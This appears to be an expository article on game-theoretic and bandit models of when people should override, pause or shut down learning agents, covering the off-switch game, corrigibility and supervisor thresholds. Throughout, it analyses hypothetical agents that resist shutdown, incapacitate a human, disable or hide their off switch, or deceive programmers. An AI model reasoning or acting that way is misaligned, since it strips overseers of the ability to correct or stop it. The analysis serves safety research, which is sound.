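# When humans should override, pause or shut down learning agents: game-theoretic and bandit models

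## Override, pause and shutdown as decisions under uncertainty

An artificial agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, such as a robot that tidies a house or a program that runs errands on a computer. A learning agent also changes its behavior with experience, so the people who deploy it cannot know in advance everything it will do, and they keep some means of intervening. A human can override the agent by replacing its proposed action with another, pause it with the option of restarting it, or shut it down permanently. Computer scientists, economists and philosophers have used small mathematical models to try to answer when a human should take each of these steps and whether the agent has any reason to allow it. Most of the models come from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, or from the study of "bandits", in which someone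 repeatedly chooses among options and learns their payoffs only by trying them.

In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing considered whether people might keep intelligent machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) took up the phrase in *The Off-Switch Game* and examined what happens when the machine can disable the switch. They found that a machine unsure of what a sensible human wants has reason to leave the switch alone. Much of the later work changes one or more of the game's assumptions. It is easier to see why this result was needed by first considering a machine that is certain of what the human wants.

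### Why an agent with a fixed objective resists being stopped

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that sufficiently capable goal-seeking systems would try to prevent harm to themselves, whatever they were designed to do. His standard example is a chess-playing robot. In a lecture published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explained that the robot can play no more games once it is turned off, so any action that lets someone turn it off scores very low by the robot's own standard of value. This argument does not depend on fear of death or instinct, and neither does the version associated with Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The off-switch game*: you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

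Russell described the coffee case in a public exchange with other researchers, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off, but the agent can press a button that incapacitates the human. Its best policy includes pressing the button. Suppose the coffee brings a reward of 1, let q be the probability that the human stops the agent before the coffee arrives, and let c be the reward the agent loses by interfering. The agent's expected reward is 1 − q if it leaves the human alone and 1 − c if it interferes, so it does better by interfering whenever q exceeds c. In Russell's example c is zero, so the agent does better by interfering if there is any chance that the human will stop it.

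Tony Zador objected in that exchange that attacking people is dangerous for a robot, since they may retaliate or send protective robots after it. This implies that c is large, which is surely right for a weak machine. Russell replied that he had only stated what is optimal in the problem as he defined it. That is also right, but it doesn't settle how large c is in other problems. It is presumably small for an agent that can disable a switch unnoticed. Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, added that the incentive disappears once the coffee has arrived, and that only a very foolish designer would leave safeguards out of the objective. The incentive does end with the errand, but a robot whose objective is to play as much good chess as possible never finishes. Russell answered the point about safeguards by citing Facebook, where capable designers had given a powerful system the wrong objective, maximising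 clicks, which by LeCun's own account the company had since abandoned.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) disputes the argument on different grounds. It claims that a chess program searches only among chess moves and its goal has meaning only within chess, so no amount of computing power would lead it to consider being unplugged. This is correct for a chess engine, but not for an agent that can operate the computer it runs on, as many software agents now can.

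The more damaging objection, to my mind the reader's as well, concerns the goals themselves.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, observes that survival may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them. An agent that also gives weight to the preferences of the people around it may do worse, by its own standards, if it resists them. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, had already allowed for exceptions, such as an agent whose goal is to turn itself off, but considered them irrelevant to most real systems. An agent therefore has reason to interfere if four conditions hold: its objective is fixed, that objective gives no weight to the human's wish to stop it, the agent has something to gain by continuing to run, and it loses little by interfering. Designers can work on each of these conditions.

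### Deference, obedience, corrigibility and interruptibility

Several terms for an agent yielding to a human sound similar but mean different things. Suppose a household robot finds a pile of papers on the kitchen table and calculates that throwing them out is the tidiest option.

The robot *defers* if it proposes an action to its owner and lets her decide whether it goes ahead. It is *obedient* if it does what she says, even when she tells it to throw out the papers and it has spotted a passport among them. *Corrigible* is broader and means willing to accept correction or shutdown. Thorstad takes four conditions from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues: a corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.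 A corrigible robot stops when its owner presses the button, even if it has already picked up the papers. It does not tell her that they are only leaflets, and it repairs the button if it sticks. In the off-switch game, *corrigible* has a narrower, numerical meaning: the agent's expected payoff from deferring is at least as high as from acting at once or switching itself off.

A robot is *safely interruptible* if it learns the same policy as it would have learned without interruptions. Suppose a robot's owner stops it every evening at six, when the baby goes to sleep. If the robot is not safely interruptible, it could learn from its rewards that tidying the nursery never brings a reward, or that it gets more reward by starting in a room where she cannot see it.

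A robot can be obedient without being corrigible. For example, it could carry out every order but hide the stop button.

### The tools

The heap of papers also illustrates the mathematics. Suppose throwing out the papers is worth 1 to the owner if they are junk and −20 if she needs them, while leaving them alone is worth 0. The robot's *prior*, the probability it holds before any further evidence, is 0.9 that the papers are junk. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. Throwing out the papers has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so the robot should leave them alone even though they are probably junk. Omohundro's lecture defends this way of choosing by showing what can go wrong with the alternatives. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using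 up time and energy without getting anywhere better.

Now the owner looks at the heap and frowns. If she frowns at two in ten heaps of junk and at eight in ten heaps that she needs, Bayes' rule gives a *posterior*, the probability after the evidence, of 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69, that the heap is junk. The robot would learn more from a plain answer. If she knows whether the heap is junk and tells the robot, it throws out the heap in the nine cases in ten when it is junk and otherwise does nothing, which raises its expected payoff from 0 to 0.9. This increase is the *value of information*. For a single decision-maker, the value of free information cannot be negative, because she can always ignore it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their result on deference as an exact analogue of that theorem.

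The owner and the robot are also playing a *game of incomplete information*, in which at least one player lacks something that another knows. That private knowledge is the player's *type*. In the off-switch game, the owner's type is how much the robot's proposed action is worth to her. She knows this value, but the robot has only a prior over it.

### The supervisor's problem

So far we have considered the switch from the agent's side. A human supervisor has her own uncertainty about what sort of agent she has, and the following hypothetical example shows how it affects her decision.

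The agent has probability p of being aligned, meaning that its conduct serves the human overseer. An aligned agent yields +1 in every round it runs, and a misaligned agent yields −2. Running the agent for one round reveals which type it is. An agent that is off yields 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, each round of delay reduces a payoff's value by 10%, so +1 in every round forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

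A supervisor who looks only one round ahead compares p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2 with 0. She runs the agent if p exceeds 2/3.

A patient supervisor gains 10 in total from an aligned agent but loses only 2 from a misaligned one, because she can shut it down after the first round. If the agent is aligned with probability p, the expected payoff from running it is 10p − 2(1 − p) = 12p − 2, which is positive if p exceeds 1/6. Given these payoffs, she is right to try an agent at p = 1/5, even though it is four times as likely to be misaligned as aligned. *Regret*, the payoff lost relative to a benchmark, gives the same threshold. If the benchmark is the best choice in hindsight, her expected regret is 2(1 − p) from running the agent and 10p from never running it, and these are equal at p = 1/6.

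These calculations assume that the switch works. If a misaligned agent disables it with probability 1/2 after the first round, the supervisor loses 2 in that round and has a 1/2 chance of losing 2 in every later round. Those later losses total 20 when valued at the second round, or 18 when discounted to the first, so the expected loss from a misaligned agent is 2 + 18/2 = 11. The expected value of running the agent is then 10p − 11(1 − p) = 21p − 11, and the threshold rises to 11/21, or about 0.52. If a misaligned agent always disables the switch, the loss is 20, the expected value of running the agent is 30p − 20, and the threshold is 2/3.

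This is the same threshold as the short-sighted supervisor's. Patience lowered the threshold because the supervisor could act on what she learned in the first round. Without a switch, she learns just as much but cannot act on it, so the information has no value to her and patience no longer lowers the threshold.

A pause gives her another way to learn. Suppose she can keep the agent idle for one round and audit it, at a cost of 1, and the audit reveals its type. An aligned agent then starts a round late and brings 0.9 × 10 = 9; a misaligned one never runs. Pausing is worth 9p − 1, so it is better than shutting down if p exceeds 1/9. With a working switch, running is better than pausing if 12p − 2 exceeds 9p − 1, which requires p above 1/3. With a switch that always fails, running is worth 30p − 20 and is better than pausing only if p exceeds 19/21, or about 0.90.

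| A misaligned agent disables the switch | No audit available: run above | Audit available: shut down below | Pause and audit between | Run above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 1/6 | 1/9 | 1/9 and 1/3 | 1/3 |
| half the time | 11/21 | 1/9 | 1/9 and 5/6 | 5/6 |
| always | 2/3 | 1/9 | 1/9 and 19/21 | 19/21 |

The lower limit of the audit range does not change, because the audit happens before the agent can interfere with the switch, but the upper limit changes a lot. At p = 0.8, the agent is worth running even for a supervisor who looks only one round ahead. But if the switch is sure to fail, the supervisor should pause to audit the agent first, because auditing is worth 6.2 and running is worth 4.

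### The one-armed bandit

Without the audit and the unreliable switch, this is a classical problem, the one-armed bandit. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, sets it up as a choice in each round between a risky arm, whose average payoff one learns by playing it, and a safe arm with a known payoff λ. The safe arm teaches nothing, so once it is the better choice it remains the better choice. The whole problem thus comes down to deciding when to give up the risky arm, a question of *optimal stopping*. Writing γ for the discount factor, the value V of a given state of knowledge satisfies

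V = max { expected payoff now + γ × expected V after the result ; λ/(1 − γ) }.

The *Gittins index* of the risky arm, named after the statistician John Gittins, is the safe payoff λ at which the two terms are equal. It is the certain payoff that is as good as the risky arm's uncertain prospects.

The supervisor's example has an index that one can work out by hand. Let an agent that is off yield λ a round instead of 0, with λ somewhere between −2 and 1. Running for a round and then keeping only an aligned agent is worth 10p + (1 − p)(−2 + 9λ), and never running is worth 10λ. The two are equal at

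λ = (12p − 2)/(1 + 9p).

At p = 1/6 the index is zero, as it should be. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) gives an equivalent definition of the index as the highest discounted average reward achievable by any choice of stopping time. The fraction has that form, with the expected payoff from running the agent as its numerator and the expected discounted number of rounds run as its denominator. That number is 10 for an aligned agent and 1 for a misaligned one. At p = 1/2 a single round loses 0.5 on average, but the index is 8/11, so the supervisor should prefer running this agent to receiving a certain 0.7 in every round.

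*Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) gives the simplest form of the resulting rule, which is to experiment if the index exceeds the sure payoff and otherwise avoid. In the prudent version, ties go to avoidance. *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (2015) shows, relatedly, that the risky arm is the only optimal choice whenever it already yields more in the current round. A supervisor who looks only one round ahead can therefore be too cautious in such problems, but never too bold.

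A decision-maker who looks only one step ahead can also try risky options in the wrong order. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) give an example in which a searcher has 10 in hand and can open two closed boxes at a cost of 1 each, keeping only the best prize. One box holds 14 with probability 1/2, the other holds 18 with probability 1/5, and both are otherwise empty. The box with the 14 has the larger expected immediate gain after the opening cost, 1 against 0.6. But opening it first, and the other only if it is empty, has an expected value of 11.3, while the reverse order has an expected value of 11.4. The box with the 18 has the higher Gittins index, 13 against 12, and opening the box with the highest index first is provably optimal for a wide class of such problems.

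That guarantee has two limits that matter for shutdown. First, Scully and Terenin define the index through a problem in which "go" and "stop" are both available at every step, but an agent that disables its switch removes "stop". Second, the audit resembles the variant in which one may take a box without opening it, where the index rule can be suboptimal. This isn't a problem with one agent and two types, because the supervisor can compare the options directly, but a supervisor of many agents with optional audits has no such simple rule.

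### Stopping a risky technology

The constructed example makes learning easy by letting one round reveal everything. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) studies a technology whose quality users can learn about only through occasional costly failures. Its example is the lithium-ion aircraft battery, which Airbus dropped from its A350 in favour of the older nickel–cadmium type after suspected battery fires on Boeing's 787. In the simplest version, a good technology never fails, so one failure proves that it is bad. Users who are optimistic enough to start should continue until the first failure and then switch permanently to the alternative. Each day without a failure makes them more confident that the technology is good.

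Slow detection increases the expected loss from a trial. Suppose the supervisor has a working switch but no audit, and a misaligned agent does damage of 2 every round but she detects it with a probability of only 1/10 per round. Her expected discounted loss before she catches it is then 2/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 10.5, and her threshold for a trial rises from 1/6 to 20/39, or about 0.51. Poor detection raises the threshold nearly as much as a switch that fails half the time. Rounds in which she detects no damage raise her belief that the agent is aligned, but slowly. From a prior of 1/2, it reaches 0.89 after twenty such rounds.

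Keller and Rady mainly study several users who watch one another's machines. Each has an incentive to free-ride on the others' trials. But the presence of others also leads users to experiment when they are so pessimistic that a lone user would have stopped, because a period without breakdowns may persuade the others to resume their trials, which provide useful information.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this kind of reasoning to a whole economy, with generative AI as the motivating case. Each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that grows faster. With probability μ the new technology is headed for a disaster, which arrives at rate λ (here a rate, no longer a safe payoff), and a sector that is using it at that moment finds with probability η that it cannot switch back. A planner should adopt the new technology in a sector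 when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη [ Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N) ].

Q_N and Q_O are the qualities of the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O their growth rates, α the sector's aptitude for the new one, δ the damage per unit of quality after a disaster, and ρ the discount rate. The left side is the gain from adopting today. The right side is the loss from being stuck after a disaster, multiplied by the chance per unit of time of getting stuck. If η were zero, the planner would adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive, and abandon it if a disaster occurred.

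As time passes without a disaster, μ falls and adoption spreads from the least dangerous sectors to the most dangerous. In one numerical example, the initial probability of disaster is 20 percent, half of the adopting sectors would be stuck, and damages range from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because damages grow along with capability, and a short delay gives up little when most of the benefit lies far ahead. In sectors where damages are smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead speeds up adoption.

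The option of learning makes this planner wait, though it made the patient supervisor bolder, because their information comes from different sources. The supervisor learns by running the agent or by paying for an audit. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that news of a disaster arrives at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology, so the planner learns as much by waiting as by adopting, and at less risk. They defend this as a simplification, and acknowledge that adopting in a few sectors as an experiment could be worthwhile if society learned something from early use. The supervisor's problem seems the closer model for an agent whose faults appear only in use, while theirs is closer when outside testing can find the faults.

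In their model, private firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too early, and possibly in the wrong order, since the sectors most dangerous to society may not be the most dangerous to the firms in them. Sector-specific taxes can correct this, and a rule that keeps the new technology out of the most harmful sectors until the risk has fallen can partly correct it. Gans models the regulation of innovations with uncertain harms and finds that liability after the fact outperforms advance restrictions in many scenarios. However, liability requires that someone can still stop the harm or pay for it, and the case for waiting is strongest where the switch may no longer work.

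## The off-switch game and why uncertainty favours deference

How far a supervisor should trust a doubtful agent depends on whether it will refrain from disabling her off switch. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues circulated in 2016 and published in 2017, the agent has no separate rule requiring it to obey the human. Like the coffee-fetching robot, it maximises expected utility, but the utility is the human's and the agent does not know exactly what it is.

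### The moves and the payoffs

The game has one human, one agent and one action the agent could take. The action is worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative. Only the human knows U, which is called her type. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) represents the agent's uncertainty as an opening move by chance, or "Nature", which draws U from a known probability distribution.

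The agent then has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer, in which case she either lets the action go ahead or presses the switch. Human and agent always receive the same payoff:

| Agent's move | Human would press the switch | Human would let the action proceed |
|---|---|---|
| act at once | U | U |
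| defer | 0 | U |
| switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The value of zero for switching the agent off is only a reference point. If U is −5, the human is 5 worse off with the action than with the agent switched off.

The agent doesn't know U because people cannot write down their own utility functions correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that even an agent with a perfect copy of the human's utility function could lack a fact that she has. A robot may know exactly how much its owner would hate to lose her passport but not know that the passport is in the heap of papers. The agent's uncertainty about U therefore covers the facts as well as her wishes.

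### The incentive to defer

Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets the action proceed when it is worth U to her. Deferring then has an expected payoff of E[π(U)U], where E stands for the average over the agent's beliefs about U. Acting at once has an expected payoff of E[U], and switching off pays 0. The incentive to defer is the difference between deferring and the better of the two alternatives:

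Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}.

Subtracting the larger of two numbers leaves the smaller of two differences, so the same quantity is

Δ = min{ E[−U(1 − π(U))], E[Uπ(U)] }.

The term with 1 − π(U) is the gain from deferring instead of acting at once, and it comes entirely from cases in which the human stops the action. The term with π(U) is the gain from deferring instead of switching off, and it comes entirely from cases in which she allows the action.

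Now suppose that the human is rational, so that π(U) is 1 when U is zero or more and 0 when U is negative. Deferring then yields the larger of U and 0. On average, this is at least as much as the robot would get from either acting at once or switching off, so Δ cannot be negative.

To see when Δ is positive, put the rational human's policy into the second formula:

Δ = min{ P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0], P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] }.

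Here P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] is the expected harm the human prevents, and P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] is the expected benefit she allows. If the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad, both amounts are positive. Δ, the smaller of the two, is then also positive, so deferring is the only optimal move. If the agent rules out either possibility, Δ is zero and deferring ties with the best alternative.

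For the robot with the heap of papers, the expected harm prevented is 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the expected benefit let through is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Δ is the smaller of the two, so the owner's answer was worth 0.9 to the robot.

The proof assumes very little about the agent. Deferring does at least as well as either alternative for every value of U, so any decision rule that respects dominance, meaning that it never ranks an option below one that does no better in any case, will rank deferring at least level with both. The agent's probabilities affect only the size of Δ, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot for a normally distributed belief. Δ grows with the standard deviation and shrinks as the mean moves away from zero in either direction, so a confident agent still has a reason to defer, but a very weak one. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, for example, Δ is about 0.08. Doubling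 the standard deviation raises it to 0.40, while doubling the mean instead cuts it to less than 0.01.

### Booking a hotel

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking outright therefore has an expected payoff of 10, the midpoint of that range, and doing nothing has a payoff of 0.

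If Rob proposes the booking and waits, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. Deferring yields 0.6 × 30 = 18, so Δ is 8. The other formula also gives 8, because Alice prevents an average loss of 20 with probability 0.4.

Neth then makes Rob more confident, with a range from −10 to 90. Booking outright now yields 40 and deferring yields 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Δ falls to 0.5. If Rob is instead pessimistic, with a range from −60 to 40, booking has an expected payoff of −10, and an assistant that could not ask would do nothing. By asking, Rob gets 0.4 × 20 = 8, because Alice approves the booking when she wants it. The agent therefore avoids switching itself off too readily for the same reason that it avoids overriding the human.

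### Free information cannot hurt

The standard reference for the theorem on free information is a 1967 article by the statistician I. J. Good, though the philosopher Frank Ramsey had proved the result decades earlier in a note that appeared in print much later, as Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. Someone can choose among several acts f now, or first learn which of several possible pieces of evidence e is true and then choose. Good's theorem is that learning first is at least as good in expectation:

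Σ P(e) × max E[f | e] ≥ max E[f],

where the sum runs over the possible pieces of evidence and each maximum is over the available acts. The proof takes the act that looks best now. The decision-maker could carry out that act whatever she learned, and on average this would give her exactly what she expects from it now. Choosing afresh after each piece of evidence is at least as good in every case, so it is at least as good on average.

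In the off-switch game, the acts are "go ahead" and "switch off", and the evidence is the human's answer. The agent would go ahead after a yes, which shows that U is at least zero, and switch off after a no, which shows that U is negative. Deferring therefore gives the same result as learning the answer and then choosing. Neth points out that the two differ in general, because an agent that defers gives up the option of going ahead after a no, though that option has no value when the human is always right.

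Good's proof also assumes that learning changes neither the available acts nor their value. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, rejects the unrestricted conclusion. This does not affect the off-switch theorem, which follows directly from the payoff table.

The human's answer is the only source of information about U in the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this an important limitation, since an agent with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats the lack of other sources as a condition for deference, alongside calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human. But if the human is always right and asking her doesn't lower the payoff, another source can at best match her, because deferring already yields the larger of U and 0, the most that any information about U could achieve.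 Another source could do better once she makes mistakes or asking her lowers the payoff.

### Lightning and certainty

The argument depends on why the agent stops. Suppose Alice has no say, but if Rob waits, there is a 40% chance that a thunderstorm cuts the power before he books, regardless of what the hotel is worth to her. Waiting then yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, compared with 10 for booking at once, so Δ is −4. Alice also stopped four bookings in ten, but Δ was 8 because she stopped the bad ones.

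A short calculation separates the two effects. Call it a correction when the agent would have acted but has to stop, or would have switched off but gets permission to act. Then

Δ = Cov(π(U), U) − |E[U]| × P(correction).

The covariance, Cov, measures how strongly permission goes together with a high U. The other term is the expected utility lost if the corrections were random. With Alice at the switch, the covariance is 12 and the loss is 0.4 × 10 = 4. With the thunderstorm, the covariance is zero and only the loss remains. An agent that regards the human as a random hazard therefore does at best equally well by deferring, so it has no reason to prefer it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken this to the earlier result of Nate Soares and colleagues, who adjusted an agent's utilities and could at best make it indifferent to the switch.

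The storm example also shows that uncertainty about its objective affects an agent's behaviour only if the agent can learn more. Otherwise, the agent acts as if it were certain of the average value. In the storm, Rob does exactly what it would do if it knew the hotel was worth 10.

Certainty about U has a similar effect even when a human controls the switch. If the agent is sure of U, then Δ is −(1 − π(U))U when U is zero or more and π(U)U when U is negative, and neither expression can be positive. If Rob is sure that the hotel is worth 10 and expects Alice to refuse it by mistake one time in a hundred, Δ is −0.1 and Rob should book without asking. Unless U is zero, an agent that is sure of U will defer only to a human who is certain to choose correctly, and even then it gains nothing by deferring. This holds whether or not the agent's certainty is justified.

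### How much uncertainty a designer should want

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examine whether a designer should make the agent as uncertain as possible. They add to the game a designer who programs the agent for a customer she has never met. The designer knows from market research how U varies among customers, and each customer can give the agent a noisy estimate of her own U. The designer can make the agent more uncertain by having it treat this estimate as noisier than it is.

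In the off-switch game, the agent's incentive to defer grows with its uncertainty, but the average value to the customer peaks when that uncertainty matches what Bayes' rule gives for the true noise level. Value falls on either side because an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one does little good.

In the simplest game, with one possible action and a human who never errs, extra uncertainty is harmless because the agent should defer anyway. If the human sometimes errs, extra uncertainty does harm because the agent may defer when it should have relied on its own evidence. It also does harm when the agent must choose which of several actions to propose.

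Suppose that only one of several hotels suits Alice. That hotel is worth 60 to her, and each of the others −40. She makes a remark that points to the right one with probability 0.8. An assistant that gives the remark its proper weight proposes that hotel, for an expected payoff of 0.8 × 60 = 48 and a Δ of 0.2 × 40 = 8. An assistant that treats the remark as noise proposes a hotel at random. With two hotels, its Δ rises to 20 but its expected payoff falls to 30. With four hotels, both are 15.

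Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern in their own calculations. The more actions an agent can choose from, the more value it must give up to reach a given incentive to defer. They conclude that incentives for oversight will probably be harder to create as the decisions of AI systems become more complex. This weakens the case for using doubt as a safety margin, because the agents that people would most like to keep correctable have very many possible actions, and exaggerated doubt would make them much less useful.

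### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The off-switch game is a simple case of a more general model. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone is trying to achieve from what she does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this into a game in which a human and an agent act in the same world, step by step, and receive the same reward at each step. The reward depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows, though both know how likely each value of θ was at the start. In the off-switch game, θ is U and the human's only choice is whether to press the switch. Because they share the reward, the human has a reason to teach and the agent has a reason to learn, without anyone programming them to do so.

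In one of their examples, a human teaches an agent her preferences through what she makes. She makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then the agent makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the agent initially considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But the agent would learn from this only that she prefers paperclips, and would make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 1, but the agent can infer that she is almost indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. This lowers the value of her own items by 0.04 and raises the value of the agent's by 3.2.

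Later authors usually call these models assistance games. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits Alan Fern and colleagues with introducing them independently in 2014. The best pair of strategies can be found by solving a planning problem for a single decision-maker, in which the agent's current belief about θ summarises everything relevant it has learned about her. Solving it usually still takes too much computation for an agent to do while running. But a program called AssistanceZero has learned to help people build in the video game Minecraft, where there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

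Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of assistance games that an agent can solve exactly with little computation. They also show how an uncertain agent can be impossible to correct. In their example, a human and a robot are building a shape from four blocks, and two are already stacked. The human wants a square, which requires the next block to go beside the stack. The robot thinks she probably wants an L, which needs one block beside the stack and one on top, in either order. She puts her block beside the stack. If the robot assumes that she moves as she would alone, then someone building a square would always make this move and someone building an L would make it half the time, so the move only doubles the odds of a square. If the robot began with a probability below 1/3 for the square, it still considers the L more likely and finishes it.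 It would also have finished the L if she had put her block on top.

No move she makes with the blocks will get her the square. A robot that expects her to choose informative moves would understand her at once, because someone who wanted an L could have shown it by putting the block on top. The off-switch game avoids this difficulty by letting the human give an answer that can have only one meaning.

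### The premises of the theorem

The conclusion that an agent does best to defer, and strictly so if it is unsure whether its action is good, relies on seven premises:

1. The agent pursues the human's utility. If Rob also valued a commission at 25, booking outright would yield 35 and deferring only 0.6 × 55 = 33.
2. The agent is uncertain about that utility and believes that the action could be either good or bad for her.
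3. The agent models her correctly, both in its probabilities for U and in how it expects her to decide. An assistant that wrongly rules out that Alice could dislike the hotel sees no benefit in asking.
4. The human is rational and informed. She knows U and lets the action proceed exactly when U is at least zero.
5. Asking costs nothing. When Rob's range is −10 to 90, a delay that costs more than 0.5 is enough to make booking outright the better choice.
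6. The agent acts once, so it has no earlier chance to influence what she wants and no later decision in which to use what it has learned.
7. The agent acts alone, and no other agent can carry out the action after she has stopped this one.

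## Deferring to a human who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider it irresponsible for a self-driving car to show a big red off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool with no adult on board. The toddler might well press it for reasons unrelated to any fault in the car. This argument depends on the child's limited understanding, so it wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

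Suppose a car has a 1% chance of faulty brakes. Driving on is worth 10 if the brakes work and −500 if they are faulty, while stopping at the roadside is worth 0. Driving on then has an expected payoff of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9. A toddler who presses the switch half the time, regardless of the state of the brakes, halves this payoff, so Δ is −2.45. An adult who stops the car for 90% of faults, and needlessly stops it 1% of the time when the brakes work, prevents an expected loss of 4.5 and forgoes an expected gain of about 0.1, so Δ is about 4.4. The car is equally uncertain about its brakes in both cases, but it should defer only to the adult.

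The car can make this distinction only if it knows how reliable its passenger is. We assume for now that it does, because wrong beliefs about her reliability raise further problems.

### Errors that become rarer as the stakes rise

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a *noisily rational* human, who lets an action worth U proceed with probability

π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)).

Here β measures how error-prone the human is, in the same units as U. If β is 1, she wrongly refuses 27% of actions worth 1 but only 0.7% of actions worth 5, and she wrongly allows actions worth −1 and −5 at the same rates. As β approaches zero, she stops making mistakes, and as it grows, her answers become random.

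Throwing out a heap of papers is worth 1 if they are junk and −20 if the robot's owner needs them. When β is 1, she almost never lets the robot throw out papers she needs, but she keeps 27% of the junk, so the value of deferring to her falls from 0.9 to 0.66. When β is 20, she keeps almost half of the junk and lets the robot throw out 27% of the heaps she needs. Deferring is then worth −0.08, and the robot should leave the heap alone without asking.

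As in the thunderstorm example, Δ is the covariance between permission and U, minus the expected loss if the corrections were random. Now suppose that the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution, also called Gaussian, with mean μ and variance σ². Integration by parts shows that, for such a belief,

Cov(π(U), U) = σ²E[π′(U)],

where π′ is the slope of π, the rate at which her probability of allowing the action rises with its value. The incentive to defer is therefore

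Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction).

The product σ²E[π′] is the gain from her judgement, and it is large when the action's value is very uncertain and her answer responds strongly to that value. For a noisily rational human, the slope π′ is π(1 − π)/β, so her judgement adds little when β is large. It also adds little when the agent can predict her answer almost perfectly, because an answer that is nearly always the same carries little information.

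### How confident an agent can be and still defer

This formula doesn't immediately show where Δ changes sign, because β affects both the gain and the loss. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact boundary as a preliminary to studying several agents. An agent with a normal belief defers to a noisily rational human if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

Take an agent with σ = 1 and μ = 0.4. If β is 1, the threshold is 0.5 and the agent defers. If β is 2, the threshold is 0.25 and it acts alone. Working out the gain and the loss separately shows why:

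| β | Threshold for the mean | Gain from her judgement | Loss if corrections were random | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 1.25 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.18 | −0.06 |

A more error-prone human corrects this agent only a little more often. Δ changes mostly because her judgement becomes less valuable.

The proof uses symmetry twice. A noisily rational human is as likely to allow an action worth U as to refuse one worth −U. Agrawal and colleagues show that Δ therefore stays the same if every U in the agent's belief changes sign. When μ is positive, the change of sign lowers the value of deferring by exactly μ, but it also lowers the value of the best alternative from μ to 0. It is therefore enough to consider agents whose μ is zero or more, for which

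Δ = −E[U/(1 + exp(U/β))] = −E[exp(−U/2β) × W(U)], with W(U) = U/(exp(U/2β) + exp(−U/2β)).

Multiplying a normal density with mean μ and variance σ² by exp(−U/2β) gives, up to a positive constant, a normal density with the same variance and mean μ − σ²/(2β). Because W(−U) = −W(U), the average of W is zero under a normal density centred on zero and positive under one centred to the right of zero. Δ is therefore zero when μ equals σ²/(2β), negative when μ is larger and positive when it is smaller.

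The threshold also determines how reliable the human must be, since the agent defers as long as β is at most σ²/(2|μ|). The more value Rob, the hotel-booking assistant, expects from a booking, the more reliable Alice must be for Rob to defer to her. Suppose Rob's belief is normal and keeps its original variance of 833. If the mean is 10, Rob defers as long as Alice's β is at most 41.7, and at that level she would approve 28% of bookings worth −40. If the mean rises to 40, her β must be at most 10.4, and at that level she would approve only 2% of such bookings.

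The threshold is proportional to the variance σ², so halving σ divides the threshold by four. With μ = 0.4 and β = 1, the agent stops deferring once σ falls below about 0.89.

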